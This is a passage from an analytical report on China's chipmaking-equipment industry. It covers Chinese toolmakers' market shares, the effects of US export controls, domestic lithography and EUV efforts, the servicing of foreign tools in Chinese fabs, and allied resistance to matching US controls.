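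The size of these funds is a poor guide to how much toolmakers receive. American Affairs reports that the Big Fund has paid out its third-phase money slowly because officials became cautious after corruption scandals. One of the few investments the journal identifies is 450 million yuan for Piotech, a maker of deposition tools, which is about 0.1% of the fund.

### How much of the equipment is Chinese

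Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the machines installed in China's fabs in 2025, up from 25% in 2024, and received 23% of what the fabs spent on new equipment in 2025. Both 2025 figures come from Jiwei, a Chinese research firm, cited in 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a Korean news report.

The two figures imply that the average Chinese machine cost about 55% as much as the average foreign one. Foreign companies sell nearly all the scanners, which are among the most expensive machines in a fab, and this explains part of the difference. Chinese toolmakers may also be cutting prices to win orders.

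The Korean report describes the 35% as the Chinese-made share of machines already in the fabs, but this is unlikely to be a share of all of them. Even if half the machines added in 2025 had been Chinese-made, the total number in Chinese fabs would have had to grow by two thirds that year to raise the share from 25% to 35%. The figure is more plausible as a share of the machines installed that year, which is how Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, seems to use it.

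The difference matters because the CSIS localisation study appears to use both measures. It puts the Chinese share at 10 to 15% before the controls and reports a rise from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. The later figures match Jiwei's count of machines, while the earlier range looks like a share of spending. Estimates based on spending throughout show a smaller rise.

| Year | Chinese share of spending on tools in China |
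|---|---|
| 2017 | 4% (Bernstein) |
| 2021 | 10% (MIR) |
| 2023 | 9.6% (CSIS), or about 15% (Bernstein) |
| 2025 | 21% (Bernstein and MIR), or 23% (Jiwei) |
| 2028 | 43% (Bernstein's forecast) |

The Chinese news site Huxiu reported Bernstein's figures for 2017, 2025 and 2028 in July 2026. 凤凰网 reported those of MIR, another research firm, a month earlier. The estimates may be based on slightly different definitions of the market, but they show that Chinese toolmakers' share roughly doubled between 2021 and 2025. Chinese spending on equipment was almost the same in 2025 as in 2024, at a little over $49 billion, so a shrinking market doesn't explain the latest gains.

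Chinese toolmakers have doubled their share from 10%, but foreign companies still get nearly four fifths of the money. The CSIS localisation study also says China has exceeded its official target of 30% for 2025, but the 2015 road map set that target for equipment at 20 to 14 nm. A count of all machines, most of them probably for older processes, can't show whether China met that target.

### Which tools Chinese firms can make

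The overall share hides large differences between kinds of tool. The shares below are Bernstein's estimates from Huxiu.

| Kind of tool | Chinese share in China | Main foreign suppliers' home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 39% | United States, Japan |
| Etching | 31% | United States, Japan |
| Cleaning | 29% | Japan, United States |
| Deposition | 27% | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
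| Inspection and metrology | 10% | United States |
| Tracks | 6% | Japan |
| Lithography | Almost none | Netherlands, Japan |

MIR's estimate for etching is higher, rising from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025. Over the same period, the Chinese share of cleaning equipment rose only from 23% to 30%. The CSIS localisation study gives 40% for etching and deposition, but this figure may again be a count of machines.

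Parts of this pattern fit the captive-customer argument well. American controls hit etching hard because Lam leads that market, and the Chinese share rose by 27 percentage points. In cleaning, where Japanese suppliers are stronger and fabs had more choice, it rose by seven points. Fabs could keep buying most tracks from Tokyo Electron, and the Chinese share of that market is still only 6%.

But American companies also dominate inspection, and losing access to KLA has raised the Chinese share only to 10%. No Chinese fab has been able to buy an EUV lithography machine since 2019, yet Chinese companies sell almost no front-end scanners. Restrictions seem to help most where a Chinese company already has a machine that works fairly well. AMEC was selling etchers to leading fabs before 2022, so it could fill orders when Lam left.

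Ion implanters are another weak area, and SMIC once complained that a shortage of them was holding back one of its Beijing fabs. In October 2026 the Chinese toolmaker Hwatsing showed an implanter at a trade fair. Its staff said the machine outperformed foreign rivals and was 95.6% Chinese in content, according to National Business Daily. Hwatsing was still validating it and expected to deliver it to a customer by the end of the year. The staff's claims deserve some caution, but a Chinese implanter that worked well would fill an important gap.

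### Older chips and advanced ones

According to the CSIS localisation study, most of the gains probably come from equipment for mature chips. Naura, for instance, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. A fab that makes only 28 nm chips can still buy many foreign tools, so its purchases of Chinese ones are partly a precaution against future rules.

Chinese tools are also moving into advanced fabs. In a Reuters story carried by GDN Online at the end of 2025, sources said Naura was testing etchers on a 7 nm line at SMIC after deploying them successfully at 14 nm. Naura also supplied etching tools for memory chips with more than 300 layers. American Affairs says SMIC has been expanding with Chinese and Japanese equipment in place of American machines. Testing at 7 nm is still far from running every wafer through Chinese machines, because a fab may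 approve an etcher for an easy layer years before using it on a difficult one.

Wang (2026) reports in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* that the memory maker YMTC plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth NAND fab from Chinese suppliers, well above the share in its existing fabs. But Li (2026) notes in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment.

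These reports are hard to reconcile with the American Affairs essay, which says that YMTC already has a "fully domestic" advanced NAND line and that its third fab will reportedly be entirely domestic. If YMTC had managed that, it would have little reason to aim for 70% in its fourth fab. NAND also needs lithography, and Bernstein finds that Chinese toolmakers have almost no sales there. Perhaps "fully domestic" excludes scanners and a few other tools, but then the phrase is misleading.

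*China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese equipment companies have record orders running into 2027, though late component deliveries could hold them up. Finding orders is therefore not the toolmakers' main problem for now. In the first half of 2026, nine of ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9% to 49.1%. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) found that gross margins mostly did not rise with sales.

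Weak margins matter because these companies still have to pay for a lot of research. AMEC spent 30% of its revenue on research in 2025, and Naura spent 18%. AMEC wants to cover 60% of the types of high-end chip equipment by 2030, about twice what it covers now. A protected market gives AMEC sales, but if prices are too low, it will need state money or new investors to pay for that expansion.

### The unwritten rule to buy Chinese

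At the end of 2025, Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half their equipment in China. The government hasn't published the rule. American Affairs describes it as unofficial guidance, probably from the industry ministry, and says officials typically reject plans that fall below 50%. They reportedly apply it mainly to older chips and give advanced fabs considerable leeway, because there may not be enough suitable Chinese machines.

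The Chinese share of a fab's equipment depends heavily on whether officials count machines or money. At the average prices implied by Jiwei's figures, a fab that bought half its machines in China would spend only about 36% of its equipment budget on them. It could meet a target based on the number of machines by buying many Chinese cleaners and furnaces while importing the expensive tools.

The rule also complicates the case against American controls. One of Reuters' sources said that Naura's etching results had improved faster because the government made fabs buy Chinese equipment. Beijing therefore deserves at least some of the credit, and it could have issued the same order without any American restrictions. But fabs would then have fought the order much harder, because they would have been giving up better machines that they were sure they could get. The controls probably made the rule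 easier to impose, even if they weren't the only reason for it.

The Korean report on Jiwei's figures attributes the growing Chinese share partly to a worldwide shortage of equipment. When a foreign toolmaker can't deliver for a year, any fab, restricted or not, has more reason to buy a Chinese machine that is available now. Some of the gains in 2025 and 2026 would therefore have happened without the controls.

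### Chinese scanners

The most important domestic machine to watch is an immersion scanner. In early 2026 SMIC appeared to be testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company half-owned by SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei and the city of Shenzhen. According to the American Affairs essay, the scanner is probably meant for 28 nm. SMEE, the older lithography company, had planned to finish a 28 nm system in late 2022 but did not deliver the first one to SMIC until the summer of 2025.

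SMIC already has enough ASML machines for the critical layers of its 7 nm chips, so it can test the Chinese scanner slowly and on easier work. In the longer term, it probably aims to make chips well below 28 nm by using multi-patterning with Chinese scanners, as it did with ASML's.

That will require much more accurate alignment than 28 nm work does, repeated on hundreds of wafers an hour for months. Chinese reports put the accuracy of the new scanner's moving stage at 1 to 2 nm, but they define accuracy in different ways. Heat in the lens, distortion of the wafer and wear also add to overlay error.

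In November 2026 SMEE showed new lithography systems at an exhibition and said that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking models were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE also said these machines were moving into volume production. If true, this is real progress, but the percentage of Chinese components doesn't show how small a feature the machines can print. The remaining components could include the ones that are hardest to replace.

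According to a 2025 claim, a fab using only Chinese machines could manage no better than about 90 nm. This can be true even if Chinese etchers work at 7 nm, because a fab can do only as well as its weakest machine, which might be an old Chinese scanner.

The 90 nm limit is consistent with a fab that uses older, dry machines. Without water between lens and wafer, the numerical aperture must stay below 1, so a 193 nm scanner can't print lines narrower than about 48 nm even in theory, and practical machines do much worse. If SMIC can use the new immersion scanner in production, the limit for an all-Chinese fab could suddenly fall to 28 nm, provided Chinese inspection tools and tracks are also good enough. In June 2026, CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* still listed lithography among the main bottlenecks.

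### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made working chips, and Reuters suggested that production use was unlikely before 2030.

The CSIS localisation study says the team reportedly used parts from older ASML EUV machines bought second-hand. According to American Affairs, this is unlikely because the team had no spare EUV machines to take apart. The team could have reused modules from DUV scanners, such as the wafer handling, vibration isolation and parts of the control software. But a DUV scanner's lenses are useless for EUV light, so the team would still have had to find or make the whole optical path from light source to wafer.

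Producing the light is an early step. The source also has to run steadily for months, while tin debris can damage the mirrors. The fab also needs resists that work with EUV light, nearly flawless masks and ways to inspect those masks. Two companies outside China, IMS Nanofabrication and NuFlare, are the leading makers of the machines that write such masks, and no Chinese company is known to have a comparable machine in production.

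The most optimistic industry observers quoted in the essay believe that a form of the prototype has existed since about 2024 and that SiCarrier is already fitting other Chinese tools around it. If they are right, Huawei's network might produce small numbers of chips below 5 nm in 2027. Nobody outside the project has confirmed this. CEIAS's assessment that the prototypes are only partly complete and probably far from reliable seems safer to rely on. China may well develop a working machine faster than ASML did, since its engineers know that the method works, but the missing pieces make 2027 hard to believe.

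### Allen's reply: the policy came first

Gregory Allen, who wrote the 2024 CSIS study of allied controls, rejects the idea that the United States gave China the ambition to replace foreign tools. A Chinese plan of 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The technical road map for Made in China 2025, which Beijing published in September 2015, set targets for tools:

- Chinese companies should supply half the equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips by 2020, and half the 90 nm lithography machines.
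- They should supply 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips by 2025.
- China should make immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

China's toolmakers also received state money before the broad American controls of 2022. AMEC received a Big Fund investment in 2015, and Naura got $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

Allen also argues that China has advanced most where nobody restricted it. It came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them while American companies could sell to it without restriction. In electric cars, Tesla's Shanghai factory bought more than 95% of its parts locally and trained suppliers and staff who went on to work with its Chinese rivals. A September 2024 review by Bernstein found that China would probably beat the targets it set in 2015 for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment. Allen thinks this suggests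 that progress depends mainly on how difficult the technology is.

The comparison with solar cells shows that free trade can also build up Chinese competitors, which people who want looser controls sometimes forget. Until October 2022, American specialists could advise Chinese toolmakers and sell them key components. Foreign toolmakers also trained Chinese fabs and sometimes did contract research for them. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers more customers but took away much of this help, so the net effect could be to speed them up or slow them down.

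But a solar-cell machine is much simpler than an immersion scanner, as Allen acknowledges, and China's success with solar equipment doesn't show what would have happened to chip tools without controls. The 2015 road map is also weaker evidence than it seems. It set a target of 50% by 2020, but China's toolmakers had only about 10% of the whole market by value in 2021. The CSIS localisation study makes a good case that what they lacked was willing customers, which the controls supplied.

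Allen's best evidence is that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers was growing very fast before the controls, and grew somewhat more slowly after 2021. Similarly, AMEC says its sales have grown by an average of more than 35% a year since 2012, according to 中华网's *全球出货突破500个反应台，中微公司先进薄膜设备成为新增长点* (2026). Both records suggest that the industry's boom began before October 2022.

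The market shares can support either side. The Chinese share rose from 4% in 2017 to 10% in 2021 and 21% in 2025. It multiplied by 2.5 in the first period and by about two in the second, a slight slowdown that Allen would expect, but the gain rose from six percentage points to eleven. Winning another tenth of a $49 billion market is harder than doubling a tiny share, so the gain in points is probably the better measure, and it supports the view that something changed after 2021.

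Allen's study was published in November 2024, too early to cover the latest gains. He suggested that Chinese fabs had temporarily bought fewer domestic machines because they were rushing to import foreign ones. If so, Chinese toolmakers' share was bound to rise once the stockpiling stopped, and it did. Chinese imports of chip equipment fell 12% in the first five months of 2026 from a year earlier, even though fabs were expanding. Some of the recent rise may therefore be earlier growth that the stockpiling delayed.

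### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

These comparisons are difficult because some controls were already in place before 2022. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. Allen himself describes this as a turning point for Chinese leaders. In 2019 YMTC began a campaign to remove American equipment, although no significant American control applied to the company at the time. The campaign involved more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers.

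YMTC's purchases suggest that the campaign had an effect. By 2021 Chinese firms supplied about a fifth of its etching equipment, roughly twice MIR's figure for the whole country. Fear of controls can speed up localisation before any control exists. This supports the critics, but relaxing the rules now might not reverse the effect, because a chipmaker that has lost a supplier once will expect to lose it again.

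Other comparisons have worse timing problems. The CSIS localisation study says China's chip output fell 9.8% in 2022 after export controls were imposed. The main controls took effect on 7 October, so they can't have caused much of the full-year fall.

In *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, Klement (2026) uses a European Commission study by Bonnet and colleagues to argue that the controls failed. US chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36%, yet China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. These figures help show who gained from lost American sales, but they are weak evidence about toolmakers, because most of the Chinese growth could have come from older chips that the controls were designed not to cover. China's share might also have risen faster without the controls.

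A better test would compare companies or tools that the controls affected with similar ones that they didn't. MIR's figures allow a very crude version. The Chinese share grew by 27 percentage points in etching and by seven in cleaning. Tighter restrictions on American etchers might explain the 20-point difference, but Chinese etching companies may already have been gaining share faster, and the comparison includes only two kinds of tool. Using inspection instead of etching could easily give an effect close to zero.

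The same difficulty would affect a larger study of Chinese companies' patents, research spending or productivity. The companies that look most capable tend to attract both US restrictions and Chinese subsidies. If a restricted company then files more patents than an unrestricted one, the cause might be the restrictions, the subsidies or the company's existing strength. The unrestricted company is also a poor comparison if it changed its plans because it feared being restricted next. Patent counts are also a weak measure of progress because a company can patent a machine that no fab will buy.

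Surveys of exporters avoid some of these problems. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82% of companies with delayed licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. But the figure combines Chinese suppliers with allied ones, so it doesn't show how often the replacement would be Chinese.

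The evidence suggests that the controls sped up Chinese toolmakers in etching, and probably in deposition, by giving them customers they would otherwise have won over slowly. The evidence is much weaker for inspection and lithography, where China still depends most on foreign machines. The controls can therefore be speeding up Chinese toolmakers while holding back Chinese chipmakers.

### The same argument about Nvidia's chips

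Nvidia and its supporters have made a similar argument for selling AI chips to China. They say that if Chinese companies can buy good American chips, they will buy fewer from Huawei, leaving it with less money and fewer users to help it improve. The first test of this argument was the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to stay within American limits. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

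In December 2025 the administration went further and approved sales of the much more powerful H200. According to the CSIS localisation study, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was planning a cap on imports of advanced AI chips. American Affairs describes ministries arguing over how many H200s to let in. Chinese AI companies wanted them, but the government worried about the effect on Chinese chipmakers. CEIAS found in June 2026 that developers still preferred Nvidia for training models.

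Beijing's reaction partly supports the argument for selling, because officials would have had less reason to limit the H200 if they had thought it harmless to Huawei. It also shows the argument's main weakness, which is that the United States can't make the Chinese government accept dependence on American chips. Allen had similarly predicted that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up replacing foreign tools. Emily Harding of CSIS, quoted in EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, said that by November 2026 some policymakers in Washington felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back Chinese industry.

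Controls on tools and memory further weaken the case for selling chips to China, because they limit how many chips Chinese fabs can make. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million AI chips a year and Chinese fabs can make only 1.5 million. If the United States sells them 1 million, the Chinese chipmakers still sell everything they make, and China ends up with 2.5 million chips instead of 1.5 million. If Chinese fabs could make 3 million, the same American sales would replace 1 million Chinese chips and add nothing to the total. American sales take business from Huawei only where Huawei could have supplied the customer itself.

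China in 2026 is much closer to the first case. Chip designers are waiting for SMIC's 7 nm capacity, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. The H200 has the same peak computing power as the H100, with more memory. About 880,000 H200s would therefore match the total computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's chips this year, but would not necessarily reduce Huawei's sales.

American chips could still slow Huawei in less direct ways. Developers who keep using Nvidia's software have less reason to fix the problems in Huawei's, and more supply could lower the price Huawei gets for each chip. Those effects might matter a lot by 2028 or 2030. In the meantime, the extra chips would let Chinese companies train and run larger models.

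The trade-off is harder to avoid with tools. American Affairs argues that relaxing tool controls is the only way Washington can hold back Chinese toolmakers. If SMIC or CXMT bought an American etching machine, AMEC or Naura would probably lose an order, but the machine would also make chips for many years. With enough such machines, Chinese fabs could begin to meet the demand that Nvidia hopes to serve. Selling tools to weaken Naura would therefore help Huawei, which chip sales are meant to weaken.

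## Whether Chinese fabs could run without foreign servicing and parts

A ban on new sales would leave China with the several hundred DUV scanners it already has, along with many foreign machines for etching, deposition and inspection. These can go on making 7 nm chips for as long as someone maintains them. Dutch and Japanese companies still maintain the machines they made for advanced Chinese fabs. American companies had to stop in 2022, and a bill in Congress would make the others stop too. Some people expect the loss of servicing to shut China's advanced fabs within a year, while others expect Chinese engineers to take over most of the work.

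### What servicing involves

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* These engineers calibrate the machines by measuring and correcting drift in the stages, lenses and sensors. They replace parts on a schedule to prevent failures, and they repair machines that break down. They also use the toolmaker's software to find faults and adjust settings.

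| Work | How often | Who does it at advanced Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating scanners and fixing faults | Continually | ASML's resident staff |
| Specialised scanner maintenance | About every six months | Often ASML, sometimes with specialists from abroad |
| Replacing worn laser parts | Depends on the number of pulses fired | ASML, with parts from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton |
| Replacing worn parts in Japanese etching and deposition tools | Regularly, depending on use | Tokyo Electron |
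| The same work on American tools | Regularly, depending on use | The fab's own engineers and outside firms |

An immersion scanner's laser needs a steady supply of replacement parts. It fires about 6,000 pulses a second, or about 95 billion a year if it fires half the time. If its discharge chambers, where the light is made, last 50 billion pulses, each scanner needs about 1.9 new sets a year, and a country with 300 scanners needs about 570.

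### The American withdrawal of 2022

The week the rule on US persons took effect, Applied, KLA and Lam were pulling employees out of YMTC or preparing to, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*. IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector* (2022) reported that Americans working for YMTC and CXMT resigned. ASML told its American managers that it was still working out which fabs the rule affected, according to the South China Morning Post, but its Dutch and Chinese engineers could carry on.

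YMTC had the most to lose, because American firms had supplied more than half of its etching equipment. Pan reported in *Tech war* in 2023 that YMTC was working with Chinese toolmakers to copy worn parts in its Lam machines, including the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place. YMTC's chairman suggested that suppliers who couldn't keep their equipment running should buy it back. The company also looked for foreign firms outside the United States to maintain its machines. A source told the South China Morning Post that without local replacements, yields would be "gradually undermined".

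In early 2023 YMTC was reportedly cutting up to 10% of its staff and reducing its equipment orders, though Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Flash Maker Slashes Jobs Amid Sanctions* attributes this partly to a weak memory market. In 2025 a TechInsights executive said YMTC could no longer expand its fabs. TechInsights thought that YMTC's machines were showing signs of age and that YMTC's research engineers would have to spend time tuning production tools, according to 3DTested's *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*.

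But nearly four years without American service had not stopped YMTC's older lines. Caixin Global (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company's first two production phases were running at their full capacity of about 160,000 wafers a month, and a third phase was due to start by the end of the year. Full capacity doesn't show how many of the chips work, and YMTC may have replaced some of the American machines.

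YMTC's market share is less useful evidence. TechInsights put it below 5% in the second quarter of 2025, while Nikkei Asia's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom* described the company as the world's third-largest NAND maker in August 2026. YMTC is unlikely to have climbed that far in a year with much the same fabs, so the share and the ranking are probably based on different measures.

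CXMT lost its American help later. Toolmakers began withdrawing staff from its DRAM fabs in mid-February 2025, after BIS changed its rules, according to TrendForce's *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025). TrendForce expected this to hurt CXMT's process development, production volume and yields. Yet CXMT's share of the world DRAM market rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). Losing American help may have slowed CXMT's growth, but its output evidently didn't collapse in the first year.

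SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that a problem during annual maintenance in early 2025 had "affected the process accuracy and yield of our products", The Edge Singapore reported. SMIC also found faults in newly installed equipment. Its quarterly revenue grew by 1.8% instead of the 6 to 8% it had forecast, according to SMM (2025), which works out at a shortfall of roughly $90 million to $140 million.

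Notebookcheck's *SMIC faces yield issues as U.S. sanctions limit tool servicing* (2025) attributes the accident to SMIC's engineers doing work they weren't qualified for because American vendors couldn't do it. That may be right, but Zhao didn't mention American vendors in the published remarks, and fabs with full support have accidents too. SMIC recovered, and N+3 chips were on sale by the end of the year.

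### What this predicts for scanners

Scanner maintenance largely continued after the American withdrawal because ASML's engineers stayed. In November 2025, McGuire told Congress that firms from allied countries were still on site at SMIC and Huawei fabs. Chinese fabs have therefore never had to run a large fleet of scanners on their own.

Chinese fabs also had more alternative sources of parts for the American machines than for advanced immersion scanners. An electrostatic chuck is hard to make, but a Chinese company that makes etching tools already has to make or buy something similar. No Chinese company has comparable experience with the scanners' lenses and lasers.

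KLA's inspection machines are a closer comparison to scanners, since they too depend on precise optics and software, and Chinese companies make few good substitutes. SMIC's most advanced fab lost American support in 2022 and still moved from N+2 to N+3, so it must have kept enough of its inspection machines working or found other ways to catch errors. This is mildly encouraging for China, but a fab can get by with inspecting fewer wafers when a machine is down, whereas every wafer has to go through the scanners dozens of times.

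### The case that fabs would fail within a year

ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts think China's advanced foreign tools would be inoperable within a year of ASML and Tokyo Electron leaving. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government was planning to let some of ASML's servicing licences lapse. According to Quartz's summary of the report, losing that support could leave some DUV machines unable to run by the next year. McGuire also thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML.

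The one-year estimate is too pessimistic for tools in general, because YMTC's older lines have lasted nearly four years without American service. It is more plausible for scanners. A scanner that needs specialised service every six months would miss two services in the first year, and it would stop if its laser parts also wore out in that time and nobody could replace them.

A scanner that still runs can also become useless for 7 nm chips, because multi-patterning tolerates very little drift. In a hypothetical fab, the share of time that scanners run at full speed falls from 60% to 45%, and the yield on a large AI chip falls from 35% to 25%. The fab then makes 46% fewer working chips, even though every scanner is still running.

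The 2024 prediction remains untested because ASML's staff were still in Chinese fabs a year later. The estimate of a year is little more than an informed guess, since none of these estimates comes with a published account of which part would fail first and how many spares the fabs hold.

### The case that fabs would cope

Most of the engineers who service foreign chipmaking tools in China wouldn't leave if the toolmakers had to withdraw. ChinaTalk found that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers in China rather than sending them from home, and that toolmakers commonly use local subcontractors. Chinese fabs could offer these engineers higher pay to keep servicing the same machines. The fabs would lose the specialists who fly in from the Netherlands for difficult jobs, and probably access to ASML's newest software.

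Some Chinese fabs already upgrade their ASML scanners without ASML's help. Current rules let the company do basic maintenance but not major upgrades, so fabs have bought stages, optics and sensors through other channels and had independent engineers install them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, says that some of these engineers are former lithography specialists and some parts come from machines dismantled abroad.

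Improving a scanner's alignment is at least as hard as repairing it, so this is good evidence that China has the skills. It is weaker evidence of how many scanners China could maintain. A few teams with second-hand parts might keep dozens in good condition but not hundreds, and ASML was still doing the routine work on the scanners that were improved.

The supply of lasers is more doubtful. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing RSLaser could replace the light sources from Cymer and Gigaphoton. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* reports that RSLaser has supplied light sources for SMEE's older scanners and that, according to Chinese media, the two companies are now developing one for a 28 nm machine. If so, RSLaser probably doesn't have a laser ready for ASML's best immersion machines. A laser for those machines has to produce light of almost exactly one wavelength,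 pulse after pulse, and work with ASML's control software.

Chinese fabs might not need a domestically made laser if Cymer and Gigaphoton kept delivering parts after ASML left. According to ChinaTalk, the bill's wording leaves open whether they could. Washington could easily stop Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary, but Japan would probably decide whether Gigaphoton could continue. That decision may matter more for China's scanners than whether ASML's engineers stay.

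### Stockpiles

Reports that Chinese chipmakers have stocked up for years seem to come from a September 2026 Financial Times article by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, which is summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Techzine reports that CXMT and YMTC have bought enough ASML machines to keep expanding in the coming years. This stockpile consists of whole scanners rather than spare parts, and it belongs to the memory makers, not SMIC.

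Unused scanners can still supply parts, but how much this helps depends on why parts fail. If sensors and circuit boards break at random, parts from one dismantled scanner can repair several others, because each needs something different. Laser chambers, however, wear out at a similar rate on every machine. On the assumptions above, 30 unused scanners would contain enough new chambers to keep only about 15 others running for a year, and the owner could no longer use those 30 to expand production.

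China could also save its parts for the most important production lines. In the harshest case considered earlier for SMIC's capacity, the equivalent of nine scanners running half the time was enough for more than a million Huawei AI chips a year. Officials could let fabs for older chips run short of parts while maintaining a few dozen of the best scanners. If a ban covered only certain fabs, parts that ASML sold legally to other fabs might also reach the banned ones. The ability to keep the most important lines supplied is the best reason to doubt that AI chip production would stop within a year. Protecting memory production as well would be harder, because CXMT also needs scanners and Huawei is already short of high-bandwidth memory.

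### Which tools China could maintain

The judgements below assume that American, Dutch and Japanese companies all stop supplying service and parts to advanced fabs.

| Tool or part | What China could use instead | Could advanced fabs manage? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition tools | Copied parts, or whole machines from AMEC and Naura | Yes, with lower yields at first |
| Tracks | Copied parts; few Chinese machines | Probably, for a few years |
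| Inspection and metrology tools | Their own engineers; Chinese machines for simple jobs | SMIC seems to have managed so far |
| Routine scanner maintenance | Engineers who used to work for ASML | Probably |
| Scanner stages and sensors | Second-hand and unauthorised parts | For some of the fleet |
| Scanner lasers | RSLaser, if its lasers prove good enough | Doubtful beyond existing stocks |
| Scanner lenses | Second-hand Zeiss lenses | Only while lens failures are rare |

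Even in the first row, substitution has drawbacks. SMIC and CXMT have both lost significant yield by using Chinese equipment, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* In 2024, a YMTC memory chip made with Chinese tools had 70 fewer layers than an earlier version. Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools* attributes the reduction largely to lower yields. All three companies kept using Chinese tools, so they evidently consider the losses bearable.

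According to Stanciuc, the main Chinese immersion scanner uses projection lenses made by Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Someone in China has therefore obtained Zeiss lenses through other channels. But the project is meant to replace ASML, so its use of Zeiss lenses suggests that no Chinese company can make lenses as good. Lenses probably last much longer than lasers, since most of the scanners ASML has sold over three decades still work.

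Chinese-built scanners could eventually replace machines that fail. Reuters reported in July 2026 that one Shanghai company planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. At 20 a year, replacing a fleet of 300 would take about 15 years, and the new scanners aren't as good as ASML's.

### How a decline would show

SMIC's wafer shipments would be a poor early warning of maintenance problems. In the first quarter of 2025, when the maintenance accident hurt yields, shipments rose by 15% but revenue rose by only 1.8%, so revenue per wafer fell by about 11%. A change in the mix of products can also lower revenue per wafer, but if it fell for several quarters while demand stayed strong, the most likely explanation would be that more chips were failing. Revenue per wafer might still not reveal trouble at the most advanced fab, because SMIC doesn't report that fab's results separately.

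Huawei's products would give better evidence. If yields fell, Huawei would probably sell fewer phones with its newest processors, or more phones with some processor cores switched off. Laboratories that cut chips open could also compare the alignment of layers in chips made before and after foreign servicing ended. They would see only chips good enough to sell, so any worsening they found would understate the problem in the fab.

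The speed of the decline would help identify its cause. A sharp fall in output in the first year would suggest that laser parts had run out. If output held up for a year or two and yields then slowly worsened, ageing stages and optics would be the more likely cause. In either case, production of older chips might fall first, because fabs would move their best scanners and remaining parts to the advanced lines.

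## Whether Washington can make its allies match its controls

The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies sell many chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs and send engineers to service them. American officials have been asking both governments to tighten their controls since at least the Biden administration. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies a few months to copy the American rules and apply US rules to their companies if they don't. By 8 December the bill was part of the annual defence bill, and the Dutch trade minister was about to fly to Washington to try to stop it.

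### Why the allies stopped short

The most obvious reason for the Netherlands to resist matching US controls is money. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, and should provide about a fifth in 2026. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, which is close to everything ASML expects to sell in China this year. The investment research firm Morningstar gives a lower range of €5 billion to €7 billion and thinks ASML could redirect most of that demand to other customers, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). If ASML sold two thirds of the machines elsewhere, it would lose roughly €1.7 billion to €2.3 billion a year, or 4 to 5% of its expected 2026 revenue.

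ChinaTalk adds that an allied company can earn as much as 25% of its income from servicing tools in China. That can't be right for ASML, which earns a quarter of its revenue from service and upgrades worldwide.

Each government also worries about imposing controls alone. If the Netherlands banned all exports of immersion scanners to China and Japan did not, Nikon could take some of ASML's orders. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes this as a coordination problem even among governments that share the American concern about China.

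Washington's allies don't fully share its goal. When the Dutch government announced its first controls on immersion scanners in March 2023, it said it wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid dependence on other countries and preserve the Dutch technological lead. Since 2022, Washington has wanted to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips generally. Selling an older scanner to a commercial chipmaker works against the American goal but not obviously against the Dutch ones.

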